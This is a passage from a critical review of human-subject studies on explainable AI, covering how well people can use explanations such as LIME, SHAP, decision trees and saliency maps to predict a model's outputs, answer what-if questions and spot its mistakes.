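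There is good evidence that people want answers of this kind. Slack and colleagues checked TalkToModel against a bank of questions that other researchers wrote after interviewing designers of AI products. TalkToModel's command language could express 30 of the 31 relevant questions. They include how accurate the predictions are, which features determined a prediction and what the system would predict if a case changed. One health worker in the study complained of having to search the dashboard without knowing where to find information, which is an obstacle in a busy clinic.

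The reply seems right for a user who has the tool and already knows what to ask. But the researchers supplied the quiz questions. Outside a quiz, developers have to choose which cases to try, and loan applicants usually cannot run the lender's model.

The facts worth retrieving also depend on the work. *Sibyl* (2021) presents a set of explanation displays for child-welfare screeners, who assess reports about children with the help of a model's risk score. One display ranks features by permutation importance. The screeners said this display seemed intuitive but might contain too much information to be practical while they were deciding on a case, and they thought it might be more useful for training. A quiz on global importance would therefore test something these screeners might want to learn beforehand but would rarely look up during a decision.

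People also fail to find the right explanation when they think they already have the answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Participants generally read an explanation correctly when it contained what they were looking for. When it didn't, they often made an assumption instead, for example by judging a feature's importance from how its ceteris paribus curve looked. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or an ordinary chat assistant, did not reliably correct these mistakes. Someone who thinks a curve has already shown them which feature matters most has little reason to look for an importance chart.

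The researchers then built a chat assistant that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the assistant explains why and provides one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, the assistant significantly improved people's ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support, for both local feature importance and ceteris paribus curves. He and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that chat assistants may make people more likely to follow a model's wrong advice. A quiz cannot detect this effect when participants can get the answers by messaging the assistant.

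## Predicting the model's output on new cases

In forward simulation, participants predict a model's hidden output either while seeing an explanation of that case or from memory of other cases. This choice greatly affects scores, because people who predict well while seeing an explanation may do no better than anyone else without it.

### Five explanation methods tested on students

For *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In each test, a student predicted the outputs of one of two neural networks. One network used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other classified film-review excerpts as positive or negative. Both were right a little over 80% of the time. Ten students took a second test with different data and a different explanation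 method. After exclusions, 39 tests and 2,166 answers remained.

Each test used one of five methods:

- LIME, which listed up to five features with their weights and its own estimate of the model's output
- Anchors, which gives an if-then rule that makes the same output very likely wherever it applies
- a decision-boundary method, which edits the case step by step until the output changes
- a prototype method, which shows the most similar stored example and scores the features that make it similar
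- a composite of the other four

In the forward simulation test, students predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new cases before and after seeing explanations of other cases. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with its true answer and the model's output, then predicted the output for an altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original case and then with one. Both tests used balanced sets of cases.

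The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after students saw explanations. The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Income data | Film reviews | Forward simulation | What-if questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.74% | 62.67% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
| LIME | +11.25 (p = .014) | +0.99 (p = .834) | +5.70 (p = .197) | +5.25 (p = .309) |
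| Anchors | +5.01 (p = .234) | +1.71 (p = .704) | +0.86 (p = .869) | +5.66 (p = .140) |
| Prototype | +1.68 (p = .711) | +3.68 (p = .421) | −2.64 (p = .566) | +9.53 (p = .032) |
| Decision boundary | +5.27 (p = .271) | −1.93 (p = .756) | −0.92 (p = .876) | +2.48 (p = .667) |
| Composite | +0.33 (p = .952) | +3.80 (p = .486) | −2.07 (p = .618) | +7.36 (p = .122) |

LIME's gain on the income data is the clearest result. LIME raised users' accuracy to about 82%, which removed more than a third of their errors. But Hase and Bansal do not report this gain separately for forward simulation and what-if questions. Across both kinds of data, LIME's gain in forward simulation was 5.70 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to 15.

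Chen, Johnson and colleagues benchmarked simulated users on forward simulation against a human score of 81.9% with LIME. This score appears to be the combined figure for the income data (70.74 + 11.25), so it partly reflects answers to what-if questions.

### Small groups and many comparisons

The 39 tests covered ten combinations of method and data, so each combination had about four students. LIME's gain on the income data comes from 179 answers. Each student gave at most 64 answers, so at least three students contributed, but probably not many more. One or two quick learners could therefore have made a large difference to the result. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 2.4 to 20.1 points.

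The table also contains 20 comparisons, which group the same answers in two ways. Even if the methods had no effect, ten independent comparisons would have a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below .05 (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A simple correction for ten comparisons lowers the threshold to .005, and neither of the two significant results falls below that.

The composite result is another reason for doubt. Students in that group saw LIME explanations of the income model alongside three other kinds of explanation, and improved by only 0.33 points. They may have had too much to read, or LIME's large gain may have been partly luck. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

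Given the same uncertainty, the other methods may well have helped. Each estimate has an interval of roughly 8 to 13 points on either side, so the study would usually have missed a true gain of five points. Hase and Bansal therefore advise caution.

Across the five methods, the average change was about zero in forward simulation and about +6 points on what-if questions, where all the estimates were positive. The separate p-values do not show this pattern. Students could see the explanation next to the altered case in the what-if test but had to rely on memory in forward simulation. The prototype method had the largest gain on what-if questions and the largest loss in forward simulation, and Hase and Bansal suggest that its explanations may help only when people see them next to the case. Prototype explanations also came from a separate neural network, so students in that group were predicting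 a slightly different model.

Students could not always predict how a change to a review would affect the model's output, even with an explanation on the screen. The film-review model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME attributed this mainly to "funny" and "moment". The altered version kept both words and replaced "sucks" with "bothers", so a reader could reasonably expect the output to stay positive, and it did. With LIME or prototype explanations, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

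LIME did not help with "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model also classified as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" made the output negative. LIME had given each word it listed a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so judging by the weights, no change to these words would matter. Across the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

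Students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the model had given its output. On the income data, they rated LIME highest on average (5.36) and the prototype method lowest (4.20), although the prototype method had the largest overall gain on what-if questions. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points on the income data, and between −2.9 and +5.2 on the reviews. Both ranges include zero, but an effect near the upper end of either would mean a strong relationship across the whole scale. The safest conclusion is that the ratings were not a reliable guide to which explanations were useful in this study.

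### A price formula in plain view

A small study can miss even a fairly large effect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same rounded prediction. Differences between groups therefore came mainly from how the model was presented.

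People who saw the two-feature model had this formula in front of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms, the formula gives $1,516,000. People who could see the weights only had to do this sum to get the model's prediction. The other groups had to estimate it from ten training apartments.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output better than the other groups (t = −12.06, p < .001). A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the United States, gave almost the same result.

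People who saw all eight weights made larger errors than any other group, including those who saw no weights, although they too had everything they needed to calculate the answer. Doing eight multiplications for every apartment is tedious, and many participants presumably tried to estimate the result instead. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the pattern appeared in both experiments.

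People may also be able to remember a very simple formula and use it later. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the price per bathroom and per square foot.

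Predicting the model's output did not help people notice when it was wrong. The model overvalues apartments with many bathrooms and few bedrooms. For example, a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1,190,000. In each of the first two experiments, people who saw the weights made worse price estimates for this apartment than those who did not. They also followed the model more closely on an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at about $1.5 million.

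In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as the others. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant when there was one.

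Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights gave people too much information, so they overlooked the odd layout. That explanation fits the eight-feature model well, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, which has only three numbers to take in. The weights may instead have drawn people's attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the number of bedrooms, which the formula doesn't use. The warning would help under either explanation.

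### Signed and unsigned bars

A display can show each feature's contribution to the case directly, so that people don't have to do the multiplication. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two such displays. The first showed signed local feature attributions, with blue bars for features that pushed the output towards one class and red bars for those that pushed it towards the other. The second showed what the researchers call feature importance, although these scores also described a single case. It included only the features that supported the model's prediction and did not show what that prediction was.

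Under the lender's formula from the first section, the unsigned display would show the same two bars for an approved applicant and a rejected one. For a high earner without large debts, SHAP gives income +0.2 and debt +0.1, and the lender approves the loan. For a low earner with large debts, it gives −0.2 and −0.1, and the lender rejects the application.

The main study had 335 online participants and used three datasets with five features each. The models, one per dataset, predicted income, forest cover type and wine quality. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback, then predicted the model's output for 18 cases with the explanation on the screen and 18 without it, in random order. A comparison group never saw explanations.

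| Explanation | Income | Forest cover | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars, on screen | 85.8% | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Unsigned bars, on screen | 80.1% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| Signed bars, seen only in practice | 79.7% | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Unsigned bars, seen only in practice | 73.7% | 58.6% | 69.1% |
| Never | 68.4% | 58.0% | 61.3% |

Showing signed bars made a large difference on every dataset, but adding up red and blue bars is again close to looking up the answer. The highest score was for forest cover, where the bars came from SHAP and so added up exactly. The bars for the other two datasets came from LIME, which only approximates the model.

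The forest-cover results show that people who predict a model's outputs well with an explanation on the screen may not be able to do so without it. Participants got 94.7% of the outputs right when they could see the signed bars. The same participants got 56.6% right without them, slightly less than the people who had never seen an explanation.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that, as a general trend, practising with explanations significantly improved people's later predictions, which they made without explanations. Their tests for the individual datasets give much weaker support. Of the six comparisons with the group that never saw explanations, only one was significant, for unsigned bars on the wine data. That group had only about 16 people per dataset, if the random assignment went as planned, so the tests could easily have missed a real benefit. On the income data, for instance, people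 who had practised with signed bars scored 11 points higher than that group, but the difference was not significant.

The comparison may also favour the groups that saw explanations. The researchers excluded 165 people who failed comprehension questions, and participants who would see the bars had to answer questions about those too, so the groups with explanations may have lost more of their weaker members.

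### How people turn bars into a prediction

Before the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting outputs. They found four strategies and wrote a simulation of each, which together make up CoAX:

- Pick a few features that seem to separate the classes, ignore the rest and recall similar cases. People without explanations did this, and so did some who had explanations but found them confusing.
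- Look at the features with the longest bars for this case and recall cases with similar values of those features.
- Decide which way each feature pushes, weigh it by the length of its bar and add up the results.
- Look for patterns in the bars alone and ignore the feature values.

With signed bars, everyone used the third strategy, because the colours showed each feature's direction. With unsigned bars, people had to work out the direction from memory, and their strategies varied. One participant concluded that a wine was "type 1" if vinegar taint had a longer bar than alcohol. This rule can fail because the same bar lengths can support opposite outputs.

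The simulated strategies predict by recalling earlier cases. Cases that resemble the new one count for more, while older cases fade and may be forgotten. The researchers matched each participant's answers in a session to the strategy that fitted best. When participants saw unsigned bars, the adding strategy best fitted 37% to 39% of sessions, depending on the dataset, and was also the most accurate. The strategy that ignores the explanation best fitted another 22% to 35%. Overall, random guessing was the best fit for 14.2% of participants.

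CoAX gave people's answers a higher average probability than standard machine-learning models did. The average (a geometric mean) was about 63% without explanations, 68% with unsigned bars and 73% with signed bars, compared with 56%, 55% and 65% for the best alternative. But a model with more adjustable parts can fit better because it is more flexible. On a measure that penalises this flexibility, CoAX was only slightly ahead without explanations and with unsigned bars. With signed bars, it was behind a small neural network, scoring 25.7 compared with 21.3, where lower is better.

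The average accuracy of CoAX's virtual participants closely followed the human averages (a correlation of 0.988). But the researchers had used the same people's answers to set the virtual participants' memory and mix of strategies, so this does not show how well CoAX would predict a new group.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then used virtual participants to explore conditions they had not tested on people. As the number of practice cases increased from 1 to 13, accuracy without an explanation rose and then levelled off. With signed bars, accuracy was high from the start, as expected if people mainly add up the bars. Increasing the number of features from one to nine lowered accuracy without an explanation, lowered it less with unsigned bars, and raised it with signed bars.

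The prediction for signed bars is doubtful because real people who saw eight weights predicted apartment prices worse than those who saw none. Both results could be right, since adding bars is easier than multiplying by weights. But CoAX does not yet account for how hard it is to read a crowded chart, which is probably why extra features cause people trouble. The researchers present CoAX's results as hypotheses to test in human studies.

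None of these experiments used a partial-dependence plot. Bin Rawshan and colleagues list such plots among the explanations CoAX does not cover, and suggest representing a reader's memory of a curve as a few straight segments. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a related study of 340 people, did test explanations of the whole model. It compared the weights of a linear approximation with the rules of a small decision tree. Weights helped more with a model of wine quality, whose features had fairly linear effects, and rules helped more with a less linear model of mushrooms. Participants predicted less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, but having to recall the weights did not reduce their accuracy.

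### Explaining borderline and misclassified cases

When people have to generalise from a few explained cases, the choice of cases should matter. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* with 46 people experienced in data science or machine learning, 22 of whom saw SHAP explanations and 24 LIME explanations. A neural network used five features to sort Boston homes into low, medium and high prices. In a trial run, participants had answered from their beliefs about features such as crime, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This prevented participants from relying on common sense, as those in Collaris and colleagues' study of house prices may have done.

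Participants studied explanations of three low-priced homes. For each of two new homes, they then answered four questions about how features affected the model's output. The model's prediction had high confidence for the first new home and lower confidence for the second, which was near the decision boundary, where a small change could alter the predicted class. Participants gained two points for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.18 for the first home to 5.55 for the second. With LIME, it changed little, from 5.42 to 6.00.

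Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are harder to understand near the decision boundary. This is plausible because the contributions in such cases are more likely to point in opposite directions. But the study used only one home of each kind, so the home near the boundary may have been harder for some other reason. Participants' impressions of difficulty did not match their performance. Of 20 people asked, 15 thought the other home was more difficult, yet none of those 15 answered the questions about the home near the boundary correctly.

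The next task was closer to forward simulation. Participants saw an explanation for one home from each price class and predicted the model's output for two others. The model misclassified both, so the true class was the wrong answer. They then answered the same questions about the same homes with extra explanations of misclassified homes and counterfactual examples, all near the decision boundary.

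| Explanation | Correct predictions at first | After extra explanations |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 15 of 44 (34%) | 23 of 44 (52%) |
| LIME | 20 of 48 (42%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

Random guessing among three classes would be right 33% of the time, so participants learned little about these homes from the first set of explanations. About three-quarters of participants said the information was not enough to extend to a new case.

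The improvement afterwards is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. Participants may have learned the model's boundary between price classes. Seeing misclassified examples may also have made them suspect that the test homes were misclassified, or they may have improved because they had already thought about the same two homes once. A group that repeated the task without the extra explanations would have helped separate these possibilities.

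The researchers also report a significantly higher "predictability" score for LIME users than for SHAP users (p = .029). The score included three questions about the effects of features, and participants got partial credit for naming the home's true price class even if they predicted the model's output incorrectly. The difference was not significant when the researchers compared only the predictions of the model's output (p = .203).

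Participants' comments suggest problems with the displays. SHAP's charts changed scale from one case to the next, so a long bar could stand for a tiny contribution. LIME's feature ranges differed between homes in the same class, which made it hard to form a general rule. Jalali and colleagues recommend fixed scales, consistent explanations, and examples near the decision boundary.

### How correct an explanation has to be

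These studies used explanations whose correctness the researchers did not control, so a low score could result from either a faulty explanation or a reader's mistake. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the classifier and its explanations. In their experiment with curves, a coloured band that looked like a heatmap of feature attributions marked the peak or valley that decided the class. Random bumps elsewhere on the curve were about as large.

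The researchers controlled how correct the explanations were by moving the band. At 85% correctness, 85% of the band covered the true stretch and the rest covered the part of the curve next to it. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of another 20 without it.

| Explanation correctness | Average accuracy | Named the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
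| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Lowering correctness from 100% to 85% did not significantly reduce accuracy (p = .059), but the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than 10 points. Accuracy fell further at 70%. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no significant difference, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues think this suggests a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%.

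The levelling off may have a simpler cause. Random guessing gives 50%, so people who scored 54.4% at 70% correctness could drop only about four more points before reaching chance. A steady decline that stopped at 50% would produce much the same numbers. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need an easier task or more correctness levels between 70% and 100%.

A misplaced band seems to have stopped people from learning the rule. At 55% correctness, the band still covered more than half of the peak or valley, so someone who knew what to look for could often have found it. But average accuracy during practice rose clearly above chance only in the group with fully correct explanations. No one in the two lowest groups got more than 75% of the test curves right.

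Even when the explanations were fully correct, only a minority of participants predicted the model's output well, and almost half of that minority could not name the model's rule. Wrong answers about the rule across the study included the curve's overall trend, its variability and the position of the band. Some good predictors who described a wrong rule may have learned which shape under the band went with which class without being able to describe it.

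Self-ratings were a poor guide to who had learned the rule. At 55% correctness, where accuracy was close to guessing, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured band when asked what the AI had used. Like the CoAX participants who looked for patterns in the bars alone, they had studied the explanation without connecting it to the underlying data.

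## Predicting what happens when an input changes

Suppose the lender from the first section gave a low earner with large debts a score of 0.1 and refused the loan. A what-if question is what the lender would decide if this applicant had no debts.

A ranking that puts income first and debt second is little help in predicting what happens if this applicant clears their debts, because it shows neither the direction nor the size of debt's effect. The PDP for debt shows both. The average score is 0.3 with large debts and 0.5 without them, so clearing the debts should add about 0.2. To predict the lender's decision, the reader also needs the applicant's own score, which is 0.1, and the cut-off, which is 0.5. Clearing the debts would raise the score to about 0.3, so the lender would refuse again.

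Even that may not be enough. Suppose another lender gives every high earner 0.5, and gives low earners 0.5 without large debts and 0.1 with them. Its PDP for debt is the same and the applicant again starts at 0.1, but clearing the debts now raises the score to 0.5 and gets the loan approved. Debt affects only low earners' scores at this lender, and the PDP hides that interaction by averaging high and low earners together. A ceteris paribus curve for the applicant would show the increase.

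No study seems to have directly tested whether people can use PDPs to predict how a model's output will change when an input changes. Researchers have instead tested people who could see the whole model, had local explanations, or used tools that let them try changes themselves.

### With the whole model in view

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 online participants all the information they needed to calculate each model's output. Each participant saw a decision tree as a flow chart, and a logistic regression and a small neural network as arithmetic worksheets. Participants first worked out a model's output for one case. The researchers then changed one feature and asked for the new output.

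The features had names like "a" and "b", so participants couldn't rely on general knowledge. Half of the changes flipped the output, so always answering "no change" would score 50%. The results cover the 930 people who passed an addition check and said they had tried.

| Model | Original case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
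| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

After correction for guessing, people knew about 55% of the what-if answers for the tree, 25% for the logistic regression and 7% for the neural network. The 7% was not significantly above zero after adjustment for the study's 28 statistical tests.

People using the tree could follow the chart again from the top, while those using the worksheets could see their earlier calculations but had no blank boxes for new ones. With the worksheets, people spent much less time on the changed case than on the original, which Slack and colleagues take as a sign that they reasoned about the change instead of recalculating. For the neural network, frequent guessing would explain the time and the score equally well.

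Reasoning about the change can be much easier than recalculating the output. In one neural-network question, "a" went from −85 to −89. Three totals halfway through the worksheet were already negative, and this network replaces negative totals with zero. The change made two of them more negative and didn't affect the third, so the output stayed the same. Someone who notices this needs almost no arithmetic, but they have to know what to look for.

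Some wrong answers came from earlier mistakes. People who had correctly calculated the logistic regression's first output got 72% of the changed cases right, compared with 46% for those who had not. But for the neural network, even people who had correctly calculated the first output got only 61% right.

The explanation was global, since it was the model itself, and the study compared scores with chance instead of with a group that had no explanation. Because the feature names were meaningless, chance is probably a fair substitute for that group. The results don't transfer directly to charts, which contain less information than the full model but spare the reader most of the arithmetic.

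### Choosing which explanations to read

In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing feature-effect charts. They recruited 200 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, to learn about a random forest that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

Participants first predicted people's incomes by intuition, before seeing any outputs or explanations. In the practice phase, they guessed the model's output for an altered version of one of those people, then saw the actual output and explanations of it. The researchers then asked a what-if question, altering the person again and highlighting the changes. Finally, participants predicted the model's outputs for the people from the first test, without help.

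Nearly all the explanations were local, meaning they explained a single prediction, and most were in words. LIME listed the most and least important features, and Anchors gave conditions that would keep the prediction the same. Others listed changes that would reverse it. Ceteris paribus explanations described the effect of changing one feature, such as that a major investment gain would switch the prediction to an income over $50,000. Participants could also see how each feature's values were distributed in the data.

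One group received all of this as a static report. The other clicked on the questions they wanted answered and read the replies in a chat window. The study compares two formats for the same explanations, but it had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either format helped.

People who chose their own questions did better on the final test (U = 1002.99, p = .004). Mindlin and colleagues give no effect size, but we can calculate one from U. Dividing U by the number of possible pairs (53 × 54) gives 0.35, so a random person who chose their questions would score higher than a random person from the other group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. If the groups did not differ, this would be 50%. The rank-biserial correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, is 0.30, a moderate effect.

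The true effect may be a little smaller, because the interactive group apparently started slightly ahead. The same calculation gives 54% for the intuition test, though that difference was not significant. The reported p-value matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .008, which is still significant.

A more serious problem is how the researchers chose which participants to analyze. They kept only 107 of the 200. They removed people who finished too quickly or failed attention checks, which is normal, but also anyone who justified their final answers by "work-life balance", a random feature that the explanations always ranked last. People who still relied on it had probably learned little from the explanations, so removing them would distort the comparison if one format produced more of them. The paper does not report how many people each group lost.

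The advantage appeared only in the final test, which measured forward simulation. The two groups did not differ significantly on the what-if questions during practice, perhaps because the highlighted changes made those questions manageable in either format, or because the practice phase was too short to show a gap. The study is therefore better evidence that choosing questions helps people predict whole cases than that it helps them predict the effect of a change.

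Records of what people clicked on suggest that how they used the explanations was related to how much they improved. Mindlin and colleagues compared the 15 members of the interactive group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most asked more questions and used the ceteris paribus explanations much more. They typically asked which features mattered most before looking at single features, whereas those who improved least more often went straight to single features. Yet both sets rated ceteris paribus explanations the least useful.

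The researchers recommend starting with an overview and then moving to details. This may be good advice, but diligent people probably click on more questions and also learn more, whatever the order. A study would have to assign the order at random to separate its effect from that of diligence.

In their pilot study, 80 computer science students working with diabetes data struggled to remember numerical thresholds and apply them to new patients. The main study switched to mostly categorical features, such as occupation. People using a PDP for glucose or age would have to remember the same kind of numbers, so they may also struggle.

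### Local explanations and changed cases

LIME showed the clearest benefit over a no-explanation baseline in the furniture experiment by Chen and colleagues. The gain was statistically significant, but participants could almost read the answer directly from LIME's weights. SHAP's scores did not allow this, and people who saw them did no better than guessing. In Hase and Bansal's test, where the edits were less predictable, the average gain was much smaller.

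Lukassen and colleagues are more optimistic about SHAP. In one of their tests, the language-model judges saw a forecast of electricity use with its SHAP values and had to say whether the forecast would go up, go down or stay about the same after the researchers changed the three most influential features. The judges were right 53.3% of the time with SHAP values alone and 57.9% of the time when they also saw a written summary, but the improvement was not significant. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the summary added little because SHAP values already contain the information about direction that the task needs.

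That seems doubtful given the furniture results, and this test cannot settle it because every judge saw the SHAP values. Always answering "up" would have scored 47%. The judges did worst when the forecast barely moved, recognising only 19% to 25% of those cases. They may have assumed that changing an influential feature must noticeably change the forecast, which is the mistake a reader would make by using feature importance to predict the effect of a change.

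For images, a local explanation usually shades the regions that influenced the output. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) tested such explanations on people with some machine learning experience. Participants saw an image and the output of a neural network for detecting buses and trains, then judged whether the output would change if a large rectangle of the image were blurred.

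Two kinds of map came from standard methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM. The researchers drew a third kind themselves, called an oracle, which highlighted a vehicle when the network had detected one and showed random speckles when it had not. Some participants saw the maps only while studying examples, and others also saw them during the test.

| Map | Seen only with the examples | Also seen in the test |
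|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 54.2% | 68.1% |

People without maps scored 56.9%, and none of the differences from this baseline was significant. But with only 42 people in seven groups, each score has a margin of error of at least 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a useful gain.

The comments participants wrote afterwards are more informative. When the network had found no bus or train in an image, its output stayed negative after the image was blurred. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern, compared with three of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps. The maps seem to have drawn attention to details of individual images and away from a simple rule about the model.

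But noticing the rule did not guarantee a good score. About half the test images contained no bus or train. If the network classified those images correctly, someone who applied the rule to them and guessed on the rest would get about 75% right. The group without maps got only 56.9%.

The same participants also judged which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. People who saw SmoothGrad maps during this test scored 48.9%, while those without maps scored 67.8% (p = .010). The difference narrowly missed the significance threshold of .0083, which Im and colleagues set to correct for multiple comparisons. People who saw the maps only with the examples scored 80.0%. Differences this large can arise by chance in groups this small, but the result is a reason not to assume that unhelpful explanations are harmless.

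### Trying a change or predicting it

People with access to a model can change an input and see what happens. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this teaches them how the model works. The 199 online participants learned about a linear model that used 15 attributes to sort graduate school applicants into four classes, from strong reject to strong accept.

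Some participants could edit an applicant's attributes and see how the decision changed, while others could only browse fixed profiles. Within each format, half saw a bar showing each attribute's weighted contribution to the decision and the cut-offs between classes. This local explanation is unusually well suited to what-if questions because it shows how far the applicant is from the next class. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

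The quiz had 12 questions. Some asked which of two changes would help an applicant more, and others asked what the model would decide for a whole profile. Three asked about the effect of raising an "unnamed attribute", so that participants could not rely on beliefs such as "good grades help".

| Group | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 |
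| Fixed profiles | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Fixed profiles with breakdown | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Editable profiles | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Editable profiles with breakdown | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Cheng and colleagues write that all four tools beat the list, but their regression shows no significant gain for the fixed profiles without a breakdown. They also report that editing added 2.06 correct answers compared with fixed profiles. Judging by the coefficients, this analysis combined the control group with one of the fixed-profile groups. Based on the scores in the table, the average advantage is about 1.6, which is still substantial.

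The advantage is harder to interpret. The paper describes participants exploring the tool and then taking the quiz, but it also describes the time as spent using the tool to answer the questions. If the tool stayed open during the quiz, people could have entered some of the changes and read off the results, as with the chat assistants. They can't have done this consistently, since even the best group missed more than a third of the questions. The paper reports only total scores, so we also don't know whether the gain came from the what-if questions.

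Arora and colleagues separate the two abilities more clearly. Besides the linear model of fake hotel reviews, they tested BERT, a neural network for text. Participants again predicted how the model would classify a review, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence, which updated as they typed. LIME and integrated gradients, another attribution method, gave local explanations by highlighting words, but only in the training reviews. Two other groups saw highlights based on the weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also saw a global list of the 20 words most strongly linked to each class.

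| Explanation during training | Correct predictions | Drop in confidence on test reviews, in points | Test reviews reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Weights of the imitation model | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Weights and global word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

The group with the word list clearly beat the no-explanation baseline at editing, but no group was significantly better at predicting. (The smaller editing gain for the linear model, three points, is borderline: the researchers call it significant, but the 95% interval in their table runs from −0.2 to 6.0.)

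People can easily apply a list of words to a new review. Local highlights cover only the words in the review on the screen, so people may learn from them which words to delete but not which to add. In the test, people who had seen the list used a word from it in about 18% of their insertions. People trained with LIME had followed its highlights closely, making 67% of their first substitutions on the top fifth of highlighted words, but those edits lowered the model's confidence less than edits guided by the other methods did.

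Participants made an average of 7.5 edits per review, so each saw the model respond to about 225 different texts. Yet they predicted its classifications only slightly better than chance. Live feedback lets people keep edits that work and undo those that don't, even if they can't predict the effects. Since the group without explanations had the same feedback, the word list must have helped people choose better edits to try.

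Choosing which changes to try can be difficult. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for image models, one participant felt that editing images helped them build rules about how changes affected the output, but many felt overwhelmed by the number of possible edits. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) presents Feature Space Navigator, a tool that lets users choose the changes themselves because people differ in which changes they find difficult to make. Its preliminary evaluation consists of worked examples on standard datasets, so it does not show what users learn.

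A simple experiment could test whether people learn to predict a model's output by trying changes to its inputs. Two groups would use the same tool for the same length of time, but one would have to write down the expected output before each change. Both would then answer what-if questions about new cases without the tool. Mindlin and colleagues had all participants guess before seeing an answer, and Arora and colleagues asked for one prediction per review, but neither study compared people who predicted the effect of each change with people who only tried the changes.

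## Finding the model's mistakes

The lender in the first section made 120 wrong decisions about its 400 past borrowers. Once the lender knows who repaid, a dashboard or chat assistant can count these mistakes. Judging whether one new decision is wrong is harder, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay. A third task is to find the regions where a model is unreliable, the kinds of case on which it often errs. For example, this lender was wrong in half of its approvals of high earners with large debts and in a tenth of its refusals of low earners with large debts.

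For the last two tasks, readers also need to know what really happens at each value of a feature, which a PDP doesn't show. They have to get that from their knowledge of the subject or from past cases with known outcomes. This is a practical consequence of the proof by Chen and colleagues that explanations derived from the model alone can't reveal its errors to someone without intuitions about the task.

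Importance scores are even less informative about mistakes. In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) used LIME to find the five most important features behind each of a retailer's sales forecasts. The features were almost the same whether the forecast was badly wrong or reasonable. Advertising costs, for instance, appeared at a rate of 18.8% for forecasts with large errors and 18.7% for the rest.

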